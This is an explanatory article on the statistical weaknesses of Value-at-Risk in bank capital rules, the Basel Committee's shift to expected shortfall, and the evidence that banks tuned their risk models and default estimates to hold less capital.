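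Volatility comes in spells. Suppose it is 1% today, rises to 2% tomorrow and stays there. The ten-day volatility is √(1 + 9 × 4) = 6.1%, but the rule, which multiplies today's volatility by √10, gives 3.2%. If volatility instead falls from 2% today to 1% tomorrow and stays there, the ten-day figure is √(4 + 9) = 3.6%, but the rule gives 6.3%. A bank using the rule will underestimate its risk just before a crisis and overestimate it as the crisis ends.

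Heavy tails cause a different error. A very large ten-day loss usually comes from one very bad day, so it is not much larger than a very large one-day loss. With a tail index of θ = 4, the most extreme losses grow by a factor of only about 10^(1/4), or 1.8, over ten days, instead of the square root of ten, or 3.2. The square-root rule can therefore give a figure that is too high or too low, and a supervisor cannot tell which without estimating ten-day losses directly, which the rule was meant to make unnecessary.

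### How far the estimates disagree

In a 2000 paper, Daníelsson had tested the common ways of calculating VaR and found that their estimates could differ as much as fivefold. The method behind RiskMetrics did worst, and none was clearly best. The forecasts were also almost as volatile as the market, and Daníelsson and colleagues worried about what would happen to a bank whose VaR doubled overnight, though the 60-day average in the rules removed most of that problem. They added that banks used only the required minimum of one year of data, although forecasts based on ten years were more precise.

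Daníelsson (2008), in *Blame the Models*, repeated the exercise with $1,000 of shares in IBM, about as easy a case as one can find. These are the one-day 99% VaR figures for 1 May 2008:

| Method | 1 year of data | 4 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past price changes applied to today's holding | $22.8 | $17.7 | $29.9 |
| Bell curve, all days weighted equally | $24.7 | $18.8 | $32.6 |
| Bell curve, recent days weighted more | $21.3 | $21.3 | $21.3 |
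| Model of how volatility rises and fades, bell curve | $25.5 | $23.4 | $24.0 |
| The same model with heavier tails | $27.6 | $20.6 | $22.9 |

The highest figure is nearly double the lowest. For the first two methods, the choice of period matters more than the choice of method, because the four-year sample covers mostly calm years and the ten-year sample includes the collapse of technology shares after 2000. The rules allowed any of these periods. Daníelsson thought the total for a large bank, which has to combine thousands of positions in many markets, was "essentially just random".

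The difficulty grows as the event becomes rarer. Embrechts and colleagues quote a former employee of HBOS, a British bank rescued in 2008, who told a parliamentary commission how the bank had estimated the frequency of one event. An outside adviser suggested once in 100,000 years. The bank thought this too optimistic and submitted once in 10,000 years, but the event happened a year and a half later.

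### Two bonds that look riskier together

Spreading money over several investments normally reduces risk, but it can increase VaR. Suppose a bond has a 0.8% chance of defaulting, in which case the owner loses 100. The chance of no loss is 99.2%, so the 99% VaR is zero. If the owner adds a second bond that has the same odds and defaults independently of the first, the chance that neither defaults is 0.992 × 0.992, or about 98.4%. This is below 99%, so the pair has a VaR of 100, although each bond alone has a VaR of zero.

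Unlike Value-at-Risk, expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 1% of outcomes, reflects the benefit of diversification in this example. A single bond defaults in 0.8% of outcomes and loses nothing in the other 0.2% of the worst 1%, so its average loss is 0.8 × 100 = 80. For the pair, both bonds default in 0.0064% of outcomes, with a loss of 200, and the rest of the worst 1% consists of losses of 100. The average is about 101, well below the total of 160 for the two bonds measured separately.

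| Portfolio | 99% VaR | 99% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| One bond | 0 | 80 |
| Two different bonds | 100 | 101 |
| Twice as much of the same bond | 0 | 160 |

Under VaR, the investor who puts everything into one bond appears to run no risk, while the one who diversifies appears to run a lot. Expected shortfall ranks them correctly because each bond's average loss in the pair's worst 1% of outcomes cannot exceed its average loss in its own worst 1%. The pair's expected shortfall therefore cannot exceed the sum of the two bonds' separate figures.

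Four mathematicians, Philippe Artzner, Freddy Delbaen, Jean-Marc Eber and David Heath, had turned this requirement into a general test. In *Coherent Measures of Risk* (1999), they called a measure coherent if it satisfies four conditions:

- A portfolio that does worse than another in every outcome has at least as much risk.
- Adding an amount of cash lowers the risk by that amount.
- Doubling every position doubles the risk.
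- The risk of two portfolios together is no more than the sum of their separate risks.

VaR meets the first three conditions but can fail the fourth, which mathematicians call subadditivity. If a bank gives each trading desk a VaR limit, the VaR of the whole bank may therefore exceed the sum of those limits. Embrechts, Alexander McNeil and Daniel Straumann had shown that VaR is subadditive for a family of distributions that includes the bell curve. The 2001 response relied on their work to argue that real credit, market and operational losses lie outside that family.

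The response recommended coherent measures in general terms. Carlo Acerbi and Dirk Tasche, in their own letter to the Committee, specifically proposed expected shortfall. They defined it as the average of exactly the worst 1% of outcomes, as in the calculation above. This precision matters because averaging all outcomes at or above VaR gives 0.8 for a single bond in the example and about 100 for the pair, so the paradox returns. The Committee therefore had a worked-out alternative in 2001, but it kept VaR in the final text of 2004.

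In a paper first circulated in 2005, Daníelsson and four co-authors found that for most traded assets the paradox does not arise at the loss levels that matter for capital. The exceptions are positions that usually lose nothing and occasionally lose a great deal, such as the bonds in the example or certain options. Embrechts and colleagues found a more serious case in operational risk. They took eight types of loss, each following a power law with θ = 2, whose 99.9% VaRs added up to 245. Banks often treated such a sum as the most they could need and deducted 10 to 30% for diversification, which left about 170 to 220. Depending on how the eight types of loss are related, the VaR of the total loss can be anywhere between 31 and 465.

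### Taleb, Jorion and the losses of 1998

Practitioners had argued about VaR before the Committee drafted Basel II. In 1997 the magazine *Derivatives Strategy* published a dispute between Nassim Taleb, then an options trader, and Philippe Jorion, who had written the textbook on VaR. Taleb said that nobody can estimate the probability of rare events from a few years of prices. He thought a wrong number was worse than none, just as a pilot is safer looking out of the window than trusting a faulty altimeter. Jorion replied that VaR was meant to give managers a rough idea of the size of their bets, which many had lacked, and not to describe the worst possible outcome. He had calculated that Orange County in California, whose investment fund lost $1.6 billion on interest rates in 1994, had a one-year VaR of about $1.1 billion at the 95% level. Even a crude figure of that size, he argued, would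 have alarmed the county's officials.

A test came the following year, when Russia defaulted in August 1998 and investors everywhere rushed into the safest assets. J.P. Morgan, which had invented RiskMetrics, used a 95% VaR, so its losses should have exceeded that figure on about 12 or 13 days in the year. They exceeded it on 20 days, nine of them between August and October. Bankers Trust lost more than its 99% VaR on five days, twice as many as expected. The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management had expected daily gains or losses of around $45 million, but it lost about $550 million on 21 August. In September, 14 banks had to rescue it.

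The evidence for banks was less damning than these cases suggest. Berkowitz and O'Brien found that most of the six American banks they studied exceeded VaR less often than expected, because their models were too cautious in normal times. But the breaches came in clusters, mostly in those same three months, and some losses went far beyond VaR, as Taleb had warned. The Committee surveyed more than 40 banks about the second half of 1998 and concluded that the capital requirement, which multiplied VaR by three, had been large enough to absorb their trading losses.

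David Viniar, Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer, described the larger surprises of August 2007 as "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Under the bell curve, not even one such move should occur in the lifetime of the universe, so the curve was evidently the wrong model.

### The case for keeping VaR

VaR is easy to understand because it is a single amount of money that a manager can compare across desks. It is also easy to check by counting the days on which losses exceeded it. Checking expected shortfall requires judging the average size of those losses, and two or three a year are too few to judge an average.

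A deeper version of this problem arises when comparing forecasters. One way to compare them is by their average penalty for errors, but this works only if the correct forecast gets the lowest average penalty. Such a penalty exists for 99% VaR. It is 99 for each unit by which the loss exceeds the forecast and 1 for each unit by which it falls short. The statistician Tilmann Gneiting proved in 2011 that no such penalty exists for expected shortfall. Other mathematicians later found a way to score forecasts of VaR and expected shortfall jointly, so the objection is weaker than it first seemed.

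Expected shortfall is also more sensitive than VaR to single observations. In 500 days of data, the worst 1% is five days. If the largest of those five losses were 50 million greater, expected shortfall would rise by 10 million and VaR would stay the same. Expected shortfall is used because it reflects the size of the largest losses, though some statisticians consider this sensitivity a weakness. When θ is at or below 1, VaR still exists but expected shortfall does not, because the average loss is infinite.

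Daníelsson, one of the critics of 2001, came to share some of these doubts. In 2008, he wrote that it was a mistake to believe banks should use tail measures instead of VaR, because most such measures could not be tested against outcomes. He described methods based on extreme value theory, which the response had recommended, as still mostly experimental. He thought models were useful for frequent small losses, such as those a desk manager watches, but that supervisors should stop using them to judge the danger of a collapse.

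Jorion defended VaR as one tool among several, and on paper the rules treated it that way. The 1996 amendment required stress tests as well as VaR. But only VaR determined the size of the modelled requirement. Because that requirement cost banks money, they had more reason to care about VaR than about the stress tests.

### Expected shortfall enters the trading rules

In May 2012, eleven years after the two letters, the Committee proposed replacing VaR with expected shortfall in its rules for trading. One reason it gave was that VaR fails to capture "tail risk", an objection the LSE group had made in 2001. Embrechts and colleagues wrote that banks and regulators had "early on brushed aside" such worries as irrelevant to practice.

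In October 2013 the Committee settled on expected shortfall at 97.5%, a better measure than VaR but set at a level that changed the requirement only modestly. If losses follow a bell curve, this is 2.34 standard deviations, almost the same as the 2.33 of a 99% VaR. If they follow a power law with θ = 3, it is about 13% higher than the 99% VaR.

The Committee adopted the reform in January 2016 and revised it in January 2019. Banks must base expected shortfall on a period of severe stress, and the multiplier falls from 3 to 1.5. They must calculate the ten-day figure directly instead of scaling it up from one day, but for assets that take longer to sell, they still scale by the square root of time, up to a horizon of 120 days. Supervisors still check the models by counting breaches of VaR because they know how to run that test.

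Countries were supposed to apply the rules from January 2022, but the pandemic delayed this to January 2023. Most of the large financial centres missed both dates. The European Union postponed its version twice, mainly because the United States had not acted, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* amending Regulation 575/2013 (2026). British banks may keep their existing models during 2027, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Implementation of Basel 3.1* (2026). In the United States, regulators published a new proposal in March 2026. Gayed's *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (2026) gives 10 December as the date of the Federal Reserve Board's vote on the final rules.

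| Jurisdiction | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Canada, Japan, Switzerland | New trading rules in force |
| European Union | Due on 1 January 2027, softened until the end of 2029 |
| Britain | Standard formula due on 1 January 2027, expected shortfall models on 1 January 2028 |
| United States | Final rules awaiting a vote |

Even where the rules apply, few banks use expected shortfall. They can instead use a standard formula with risk weights fixed by regulators, and Wood (2026), in *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*, reports that UBS and the Bank of Montreal chose it. The models come with demanding conditions. Each trading desk must show that its model explains its actual profits and losses, and a bank must hold extra capital for any risk whose price it cannot observe often enough. The European Commission acknowledged a "very limited adoption worldwide"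 of the new models and accepted that desks sometimes fail the test for reasons other than a bad model. For three years it will use the test only for monitoring and let banks run the calculation weekly instead of daily.

Bautzer (2026) found in October, in *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption*, that this relief had done little to attract European banks. In *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say*, Wilkes (2026) reported that risk managers expected only a small increase from further changes. Banks with approved models in the European Union, Britain and the United States still use VaR to calculate their trading requirements.

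Expected shortfall would not remove the disagreement between methods that Daníelsson found in 2000. It depends on the same short records and assumptions about how prices move together as Value-at-Risk, and it is harder to estimate from them because a bank must work out the sizes of its rarest losses as well as their frequency.

The Committee also did not extend the change to loans, which make up most of many banks' assets. The IRB formula still calculates a 99.9% VaR, meaning the losses in an economy so bad that it occurs once in a thousand years. The paradox of the two bonds does not arise, because the formula adds up the requirements for individual loans. But the formula does not account for how much worse than this threshold the economy can get, and supervisors would need many centuries of default data to check whether the threshold is in the right place.

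## The warning that banks would tune their models to lower capital

VaR would have these statistical faults even if every bank used its model in good faith. But a bank that reports less risk needs less capital, so it has a reason to prefer whatever makes the reported figure smaller. Model gaming means choosing models, inputs or positions so that measured risk falls while actual risk does not. A bank can do this in several ways:

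- It can take positions whose losses lie beyond the VaR threshold.
- It can pick the model, or the stretch of past data, that gives the lowest figure.
- Under the IRB approach, it can report low probabilities of default for its borrowers.

In their 2001 response, Daníelsson and colleagues described only one way a bank could lower its capital requirement, which was to take positions whose losses fell beyond the VaR threshold. They noted in one short paragraph that a bank could do this legally, for example with options. They used the wide disagreement between models to show that VaR was unreliable, but did not add that a bank could choose the model that gave the lowest figure. Nor did they predict that banks would understate default risk. They complained that the Committee had not considered how banks would react to its rules, but they worried most that banks would sell assets in a crisis.

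Catarineu-Rabell and colleagues added another part of the warning in 2002, when they showed that banks would prefer rating systems that let them lend more in good years. Daníelsson himself wrote about the incentive to use optimistic models in 2008, after the crisis had begun.

### Selling an option to lower VaR

Suppose a bank's trading portfolio has 1,000 equally likely results for tomorrow. The bank loses more than 10 in exactly ten of them and 20 in the worst, so its one-day 99% VaR is 10. It then sells an option for 1 that obliges it to pay 100 if share prices collapse. The collapse has a 0.5% chance of happening, and it happens in the five cases where the bank was already losing most.

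| | Before the sale | After the sale |
|---|---|---|
| 99% VaR | 10 | 9 |
| Average loss in the worst 1% | 14 | 63 |
| Worst loss | 20 | 119 |

The bank keeps the 1 in every case, so in the ten cases where it used to lose more than 10, it now loses more than 9. This lowers its one-day VaR by 1. The 1996 rule required capital of about 9.5 times that VaR, so the bank would eventually need 9.5 less capital. The trade also looks profitable, because the option brings in 1 and costs 0.5 on average. A trader who sold one every day would report a gain on 199 days out of 200.

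The trick works only if the option loses money in the same crises as the bank's other investments, as options on share prices usually do. If the five payments fell on unrelated days, the bank would have about fifteen large losses in 1,000 days instead of ten, and its VaR would normally rise. A bank that games VaR in this way therefore becomes weaker in the crises that capital is meant for.

Something similar happened at UBS. The Swiss bank told its shareholders in 2008 that it had bought top-rated mortgage securities and typically insured only the first 2 to 4% of possible losses. Because it treated the securities as fully hedged, they added nothing to its VaR, but they caused a large part of its losses in 2007. UBS blamed the pursuit of growth and poor risk control, and its account did not show that anyone had designed the trades to lower VaR.

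### Why supervisors rarely catch it

Counting breaches, the days on which losses exceed VaR, cannot reveal the option in the example, because the bank breaches its VaR in ten cases out of 1,000 both before and after selling it.

A model that understates risk across the board does produce more breaches, but a year has only about 250 trading days. Under the 1996 amendment, a bank kept the normal multiplier of three if it had no more than four breaches in a year. If trading results follow a bell curve, these are its chances of passing:

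| Reported VaR | Breaches expected in a year | Chance of four or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2.5 | 89% |
| 10% too low | 4.5 | 52% |
| 20% too low | 7.8 | 11% |

About one honest bank in nine would fail the test, while a bank that understated its VaR by 10% would pass about half the time. The penalty for failing was also mild. Eight breaches raised the multiplier from 3 to 3.75. A bank that had reported 80% of its true VaR would then need capital of 3.75 × 0.8 = 3 times its true VaR, which is what an honest bank already needed. Unless the supervisor withdrew its approval of the model, the bank lost only its future capital savings.

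American officials knew about the weakness before the rule took effect. The Federal Reserve Board's *Capital Requirements for Market Risk* (1995), a request for public comment, explained that such tests have little statistical power to detect even models that substantially underestimate losses.

Understated risk is even harder to detect in loans. Suppose a bank has 200 borrowers with a true annual default probability of 1% but reports 0.5%, which lowers its capital requirement from 7.4% to 5.6% of each loan. The bank has predicted one default a year when it should expect two. Even if the borrowers default independently, about 40% of years will have no more than one default. Defaults cluster in recessions, so the estimate can look accurate for much longer.

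Daníelsson and his co-authors had warned that banks employed more modelling specialists than their supervisors did. McNamara and colleagues recount that after the crisis, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the supervisor of America's national banks, increased its staff of quantitative economists from 31 to 53. An unnamed Treasury official called the effort a waste of time, partly because government modellers had less experience than those at the banks. Some banks complained that they now had to run one model for their business and another for their supervisors, although one of the original arguments for internal models had been that they would avoid such duplication.

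### Blum's case for a limit that ignores risk

If supervisors cannot reliably catch false reports, they have to give banks an incentive to report honestly. In *Why 'Basel II' May Need a Leverage Ratio Restriction* (2007), Jürg Blum, an economist at the Swiss National Bank, analysed when this is possible for supervisors with a limited ability to identify or punish dishonest banks.

In a hypothetical example, a bank with 100 of risky loans should hold 8 of capital, while a bank with 100 of safe loans needs only 3. If capital costs 10% a year more than deposits, the risky bank saves 0.5 a year by reporting its loans as safe. If the supervisor catches one false report in ten, the fine must exceed 5 to make lying unprofitable. But a bank with only 3 of capital cannot pay more than 3, so lying is still profitable.

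Suppose a leverage ratio also requires every bank to have capital of at least 5, whatever its risk. Lying then saves only 0.3 a year, and the supervisor can collect up to 5. The expected fine, a tenth of 5, is 0.5. This is now larger than the saving, so the bank tells the truth. In Blum's model the ratio also makes shareholders more careful, because they have more of their own money to lose if the bank fails.

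A low leverage ratio could lead banks that specialise in safe loans to take on riskier ones. Kiema and Jokivuolle (2011) modelled this effect in *Leverage ratio requirement, credit allocation and bank stability*. A ratio of 3% makes safe lending less profitable, so these banks add riskier loans, and more banks end up holding both kinds. If the supposedly safe loans then turn out to be much riskier than expected, more banks may fail than before. Higher ratios probably avoid the problem by giving every bank enough capital to survive.

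By 2009 the Basel Committee had accepted Blum's premise. It said it was adding a leverage ratio to the rules partly to guard against "attempts to game the risk based requirements".

### Letting a bank name its own maximum loss

Two Federal Reserve economists, Paul Kupiec and James O'Brien, proposed a more radical approach, and the Board asked for comments on it in 1995. A bank would state how much capital it was setting aside for trading losses over the next three or six months. If it lost more than that, it would face a penalty that grew with the excess, such as a fine or a higher capital requirement. Supervisors might still review how the bank managed its risks, but its capital requirement would no longer depend on the accuracy of its model. In *The Pre-Commitment Approach* (1997), Kupiec and O'Brien analysed how banks with insured deposits would respond.

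A bank would raise its limit until one more unit of capital cost as much as it saved in expected fines. For a fine proportional to the excess loss, this means

cost of capital = fine per unit of excess loss × chance of exceeding the limit

If capital costs 2.5% a quarter and the fine is 2.5 times the excess, a bank chooses a limit that it expects to exceed 1% of the time. A bank whose capital costs 5% a quarter will accept a 2% chance under the same fine. To get both banks to choose the same probability, the regulator would have to set a different fine for each, so it would need to know each bank's cost of capital.

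Ten large banks tried the scheme from October 1996 to September 1997. Considine (1998), president of the New York Clearing House, which organised the trial, reported the results in *Pilot Exercise*. The banks' quarterly trading profits ranged from 0.42 to 6.6 times the limits they had named, and none made a loss in any quarter. Their limits were generally well below the capital the model rule would have required. The banks concluded that the scheme was viable and that disclosure was the right penalty for exceeding a limit.

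In *Commentary* (1998), Patrick Parkinson, a Federal Reserve official, objected that no bank would have exceeded its limit even if it had named zero. He also thought that weak banks might ignore a fine they would not survive to pay, a problem close to the one Blum later analysed. As a compromise, he proposed letting banks name a limit below three times VaR, subject to a minimum. A bank that exceeded its limit would return to the model rule with a multiplier above three. The Basel Committee was not actively considering the original scheme in 1998 and never adopted it.

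### Trading losses when capital was scarce

The first good evidence suggested that banks were not understating VaR to save capital. Berkowitz and O'Brien (the same James O'Brien) had found that most banks' VaR figures were too cautious in normal times. They also reported in 2002 that a simple statistical model of each bank's daily profits would have given lower figures and followed changes in volatility better. A bank trying to save capital would be unlikely to choose a worse model that gave a higher figure. But the figures may have been less cautious than they seemed, because daily trading profits included customer fees, which offset the losses that VaR was supposed to predict.

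The evidence changed once researchers had data from a crisis. For *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (2017), Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng collected 497 quarterly observations of VaR figures and breaches from the published reports of 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe. Over a quarter of 63 trading days, an accurate 99% VaR should produce an average of 0.63 breaches.

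| Period | Average breaches per bank in a quarter |
|---|---|
| 2002–06 | 0.09 |
| 2007–09 | 1.52 |
| 2010–13 | 0.15 |

These averages show only that the models were cautious in calm years and failed in the crisis. To look for a motive, the three economists tested whether a bank had more breaches after its own equity fell, allowing for anything that affected all banks in the same quarter. When equity relative to assets fell by one standard deviation, a bank had 1.17 more breaches in the following quarter, an increase of more than twice the overall average of 0.54. Greater risk-taking alone cannot explain this, since a riskier portfolio should have a higher VaR and the same number of breaches.

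They also compared banks just above and just below the line of four breaches in the past year. The fifth breach brings much of the penalty, so a bank with four has a stronger reason to avoid another than a bank with five. Banks just above the line had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as those just below. When banks had little equity, their reported VaR also followed past market volatility less closely, so they may have been adjusting their volatility estimates.

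Slow-reacting models could produce the same pattern without anyone intending it. Bank of America, for example, calculated VaR from three years of past prices, and a model of that kind reacts slowly when markets turn. A bank with such a model could lose money in one quarter, begin the next with less equity and keep breaching its VaR. It would also be likely to end up just above the four-breach line. Begley and colleagues still found their result after allowing for earlier breaches and market volatility, so slow models probably don't fully explain it. But 16 banks and one major crisis are a small basis for a general conclusion.

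The studies are compatible if banks report cautiously when they have plenty of capital and less cautiously when it runs short. The amounts at stake were moderate. In 2008 the VaR-based requirement averaged about 4% of these banks' core capital and reached 13% at the most exposed bank.

### JPMorgan's new model

In January 2012 JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits, was exceeding its VaR limit because of a huge position in credit derivatives. At the end of the month the bank approved a new model that cut the office's VaR by about half, and it reported an average VaR of $67 million for the first quarter. GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR* reported that the bank returned to the old method on 10 May and restated the average as $129 million. The position eventually lost about $6.2 billion, 48 times the restated figure.

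JPMorgan's internal inquiry found that the new model ran on spreadsheets that employees updated by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which probably halved the estimated volatility. A Senate inquiry in 2013 concluded that the office had rushed the model into use while the office was over its limit, and that its staff had looked for ways to lower risk-weighted assets by changing models.

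The spreadsheet error was probably accidental. If it had doubled the VaR figure, the traders would have had every reason to find it at once, but it lowered the figure, so the people closest to the model had little reason to look. In this way, banks can end up with models that understate risk even if nobody enters a false number.

### When banks disagree about the same assets

Different banks' models, like JPMorgan's two, can give very different figures for the same portfolio. McNamara and colleagues describe how, in 2013, the Basel Committee asked 17 banks to calculate the capital needed for the same imaginary trading portfolios. For one broadly diversified portfolio, the results ranged from €8.6 million to €18.5 million, and for another from €6.3 million to €19.7 million. An earlier round with 15 banks and simpler products had produced a similar spread. The European Banking Authority, which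 coordinates the EU's supervisors, also found large differences when it compared how 35 banks assessed governments, other banks and large companies.

None of this proves that banks tuned their models to lower capital. In the trading exercise, much of the variation came from how many years of data a model used and how it combined different kinds of risk. For loans, banks defined default differently, used finer or coarser rating scales, and lacked data on borrowers that almost never default. The Committee also considers some variety among models good for financial stability.

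However, honest disagreement over models should be unrelated to how much a bank needs the capital. In *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found that the risk banks reported varied systematically with the simulation method, the holding period and the amount of past data they used. Banks with little equity tended to choose the less conservative methods. This is the most direct evidence that banks pick models for the figures they produce, although a bank short of capital may simply be unable to afford a better model.

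Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, found the same pattern in syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly to one borrower. Banks with less capital reported lower risk than other banks in the same syndicate. The result held after controlling for lasting differences between banks, so it cannot be explained by some banks being consistently more optimistic than others.

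### German loans under both methods

Germany introduced the IRB approach gradually. Behn and Haselmann had used this to study lending in the crisis, and in a research brief for the Cato Institute, they and Vikrant Vig used it to test the banks' risk estimates. They compared loans already under the IRB approach with loans still waiting for the supervisor's approval. Banks estimated default probabilities for both groups, but only the estimates for the IRB loans affected how much capital they had to hold.

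The IRB loans had lower reported default probabilities and lower risk weights, yet more of them defaulted and the banks lost more on them. The pattern appeared in every year to 2012. It also held among loans to the same company in the same year, which largely rules out worse economic conditions for one group of borrowers as the explanation.

Banks also charged higher interest on the IRB loans, including when they lent to the same company. This suggests that they knew the loans were riskier than their reports implied. Interest rates also depend on things like collateral and competition, so this evidence of intent is weaker than the evidence from defaults that the reports were wrong. In the final version of their study, published in 2022, the three economists found that banks understated risk more when they had more to gain from it, a pattern that honest modelling mistakes would not normally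 produce.

The supervisor had delayed each approval until satisfied that the model was reliable. Banks that adopted the IRB approach then needed less capital and increased their lending by about 9% compared with banks that did not. Behn, Haselmann and Vig concluded that simpler and more transparent rules would do more for stability. Their evidence more firmly supports the narrower claim that supervisory approval did not ensure that banks made honest estimates.

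### The Committee's limits on models

The flatter curve of November 2001 had already reduced the benefit to banks of understating default probabilities, whether or not the Committee intended this. Reporting a probability of 0.5% instead of 1% would have cut a loan's capital requirement by more than a third under the January 2001 formula, but cuts it by only about a quarter under the final formula.

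In its first years, Basel II also set a floor on each bank's capital requirement, starting at 95% of the requirement under the 1988 rules and declining to 80%. The floor was meant to prevent sudden drops, but it had little lasting effect. According to the consultancy Risk Control Limited (2020), it did not constrain most large banks, and some countries did not require banks to calculate it.

In December 2017 the Committee went further and raised the lowest default probability a bank may use for a company from 0.03% to 0.05%. It also barred banks from using their own estimates of loss given default for large companies and other banks, which default too rarely for the estimates to be checked. Above all, it required a bank's total risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5% of what the standard methods would give.

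Suppose a bank has risk-weighted assets of 1,000 under the standard methods and 600 under its models. The floor raises the 600 to 725, and the capital requirement at 8% rises from 48 to 58. The bank gains nothing by reducing its model's figure further. But a bank whose models give 900 can still save capital by lowering that figure towards 725. The floor also applies to the bank's total, so a very low estimate for one group of loans may not trigger it if the estimates for other loans are high.

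According to Risk Control Limited, two of the Committee's reasons for the floor were to reduce the differences between banks' risk weights and to raise the weights for loans that seldom default. But the floor partly brings back the fault of the 1988 accord, because the standard methods put many different companies in the same category.

The pandemic delayed both the floor and the new trading rules to January 2023, and countries have since set different timetables for the floor. A 2024 European Union law introduced it at 50% in January 2025 and raises it in steps to 72.5% in 2030, with concessions for some loans until the end of 2032. Britain's version is due to start on 1 January 2027. Canada moved faster and had reached 67.5% when it postponed further increases indefinitely in February 2025.

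American law has been stricter since 2010, because large banks may not use their models to go below the standard requirement at all. In July 2023 regulators proposed ending banks' use of models for credit risk. Federal Financial Analytics' *Market-Risk Capital Standards* (2023) noted that the plan would also strictly limit models for trading and could raise capital requirements for trading by as much as 70%. After banks fiercely opposed the plan, regulators replaced it with the March 2026 proposal, which was still awaiting a final vote in early December.

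## The American dispute over falling capital and the leverage ratio

American rules became stricter than the Basel Committee's partly because of a dispute in 2005. One of the country's bank regulators calculated that Basel II would let large banks operate with so little capital that existing American law would require officials to intervene. The regulator measured capital by the leverage ratio, which ignores risk weights. Five years earlier, a group of mostly academic critics had urged the Committee to adopt a leverage ratio rule.

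### The Shadow Financial Regulatory Committee

The Shadow Financial Regulatory Committee was a group of American banking specialists, mostly professors of economics, finance or law, who had commented on financial policy since 1986. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, sponsored the group, and its members generally preferred market solutions to regulation. *Reforming Bank Capital Regulation* (Kaufman, Litan and colleagues, 2000) gave the group's full response to the Basel Committee's first proposal.

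Kaufman and his co-authors wanted to abolish risk weights and require a large bank to hold capital of about 10% of its total assets and off-balance-sheet commitments, measured at market values. American banks then averaged about 8% of assets. Kaufman and his co-authors reasoned that banks should have as much capital as their lenders would demand without government backing. American banks had about 15% before federal deposit insurance began in 1933, and large finance companies, which take no insured deposits, had about 11% in 1996.

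Banks could meet the requirement with equity or with subordinated debt, which is repaid only after all the bank's other debts. Any bank with assets above $10 billion would have to issue subordinated debt worth at least 2% of its assets and commitments. Investors who hold this debt get only their interest if the bank's gamble succeeds, but they are next to lose money if it fails and wipes out the shareholders. They would therefore charge a risky bank more, and the interest rate would be a public warning that supervisors could not easily ignore. The law would forbid the government to rescue these investors, so that they really were at risk.

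Supervisors would also have to act at fixed thresholds as a bank's capital fell. Two of the group's members, George Benston and George Kaufman, had proposed this in 1988, and Congress adopted much of it in 1991 under the name "prompt corrective action".

The Shadow Financial Regulatory Committee responded to the second proposal in *The Basel Committee's Revised Capital Accord Proposal* (2001), a seven-page statement dated 26 February. The Basel Committee's list of comments includes a seven-page letter from the group, probably the same text. The members called the proposal "seemingly precise" but not accurate. They objected most to the discretion it gave banks and national supervisors. Banks could choose how to have their risks rated, and supervisors would decide which models to accept and whether to punish a bank whose model kept understating its risks. With rules this complicated, outsiders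 could hardly tell when a supervisor was being lenient. If the Basel Committee would not rely on subordinated debt, the group would have preferred that it drop the new capital requirements and just make banks disclose more.

They expected agencies to inflate ratings once a good rating reduced a bank's capital requirement, which was a better prediction than anything the LSE group wrote about credit ratings. In 2000 they already cited research suggesting that this was happening in securitisation. Their remedy looks weaker in hindsight. In early 2007 the price of insuring large banks' debt against default was close to a record low, so investors gave no useful warning. In 2008 governments protected subordinated lenders at most of the large banks they rescued. The proposed law would have forbidden this, but a government facing a collapse might well have changed it.

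The Shadow Financial Regulatory Committee repeated its case for subordinated debt in *The Latest Revisions to Basel II and Implementation Plans in the United States* (2003). The Basel Committee never adopted the idea.

### Twenty-six banks try out the new rules

American officials were also divided. In a study that the Committee began in October 2002, 365 banks in 43 countries calculated how its planned rules would change their capital requirements. The average requirement hardly changed, and in 2003 the Committee's secretary general told Institutional Investor that the results were "quite convincing". John Hawke, who supervised America's national banks as Comptroller of the Currency, considered them unreliable because banks had lacked data and misunderstood some of the rules. He wanted another impact study before agreeing to anything, while Roger Ferguson of the Federal Reserve wanted to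 finish the rules by the end of the year. A risk officer at a large American bank said that if the industry was going to implement Basel, it wanted "to have lower capital".

The further study, QIS-4, began on 29 October 2004, four months after the Committee published its final text. Four American agencies ran it: the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which Hawke had led, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of Thrift Supervision. They asked 26 banking groups to calculate their minimum capital under the existing American rules and under Basel II's most advanced methods, the only ones the United States planned to use. The OCC's *Summary Findings of the Fourth Quantitative Impact Study* (2006) gives the results. Tier 1 is the main tier of capital, mostly shareholders' equity and published reserves.

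| Change in minimum requirement | All 26 groups combined | Median group |
|---|---|---|
| Total capital | −15.5% | −26% |
| Tier 1 capital | −22% | −31% |

The combined figures are smaller because they give more weight to groups with large requirements, which tended to have smaller reductions. The study also left out the Committee's planned 6% increase in the credit risk requirement. Even if that increase had applied to the whole requirement, the combined total would have fallen by about 10%.

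The averages hid large differences. One group's requirement fell by 47%, while another's rose by 56%. Requirements fell by 74% for home equity loans (further borrowing against a house) and 61% for other mortgages, but rose by 66% for credit cards. Some of this variation was intended, since the old rules had treated very different loans alike.

The differences between banks' figures for the same loans were harder to defend. The agencies asked several banks about large company loans that the banks had made jointly. Capital requirements for identical loans ranged from 30% below one benchmark bank's figure to 190% above it. Risk weights for mortgages with the same characteristics ranged from 5% to 80%, so one bank would need 0.4 of capital for a mortgage of 100 and another would need 6.4.

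### Early estimates from good times

Supporters of Basel II had a reasonable objection to these figures. Banks had made the estimates on a "best-efforts" basis, with unfinished systems, and no supervisor had checked them. The American economy was also doing well in 2004, and since the new requirements would rise in recessions, a study that year was bound to show low requirements. The agencies estimated that requirements for some kinds of loan could vary by 20% or more over the economic cycle.

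Better data could have raised or lowered the result. Only a handful of banks had estimated their losses given default for a downturn, as the rules required, and many lacked the required five years of data, so their capital requirements may have been too low. But few had taken credit for guarantees and collateral, and some had made deliberately cautious guesses where data were missing. The agencies could not determine which errors were larger.

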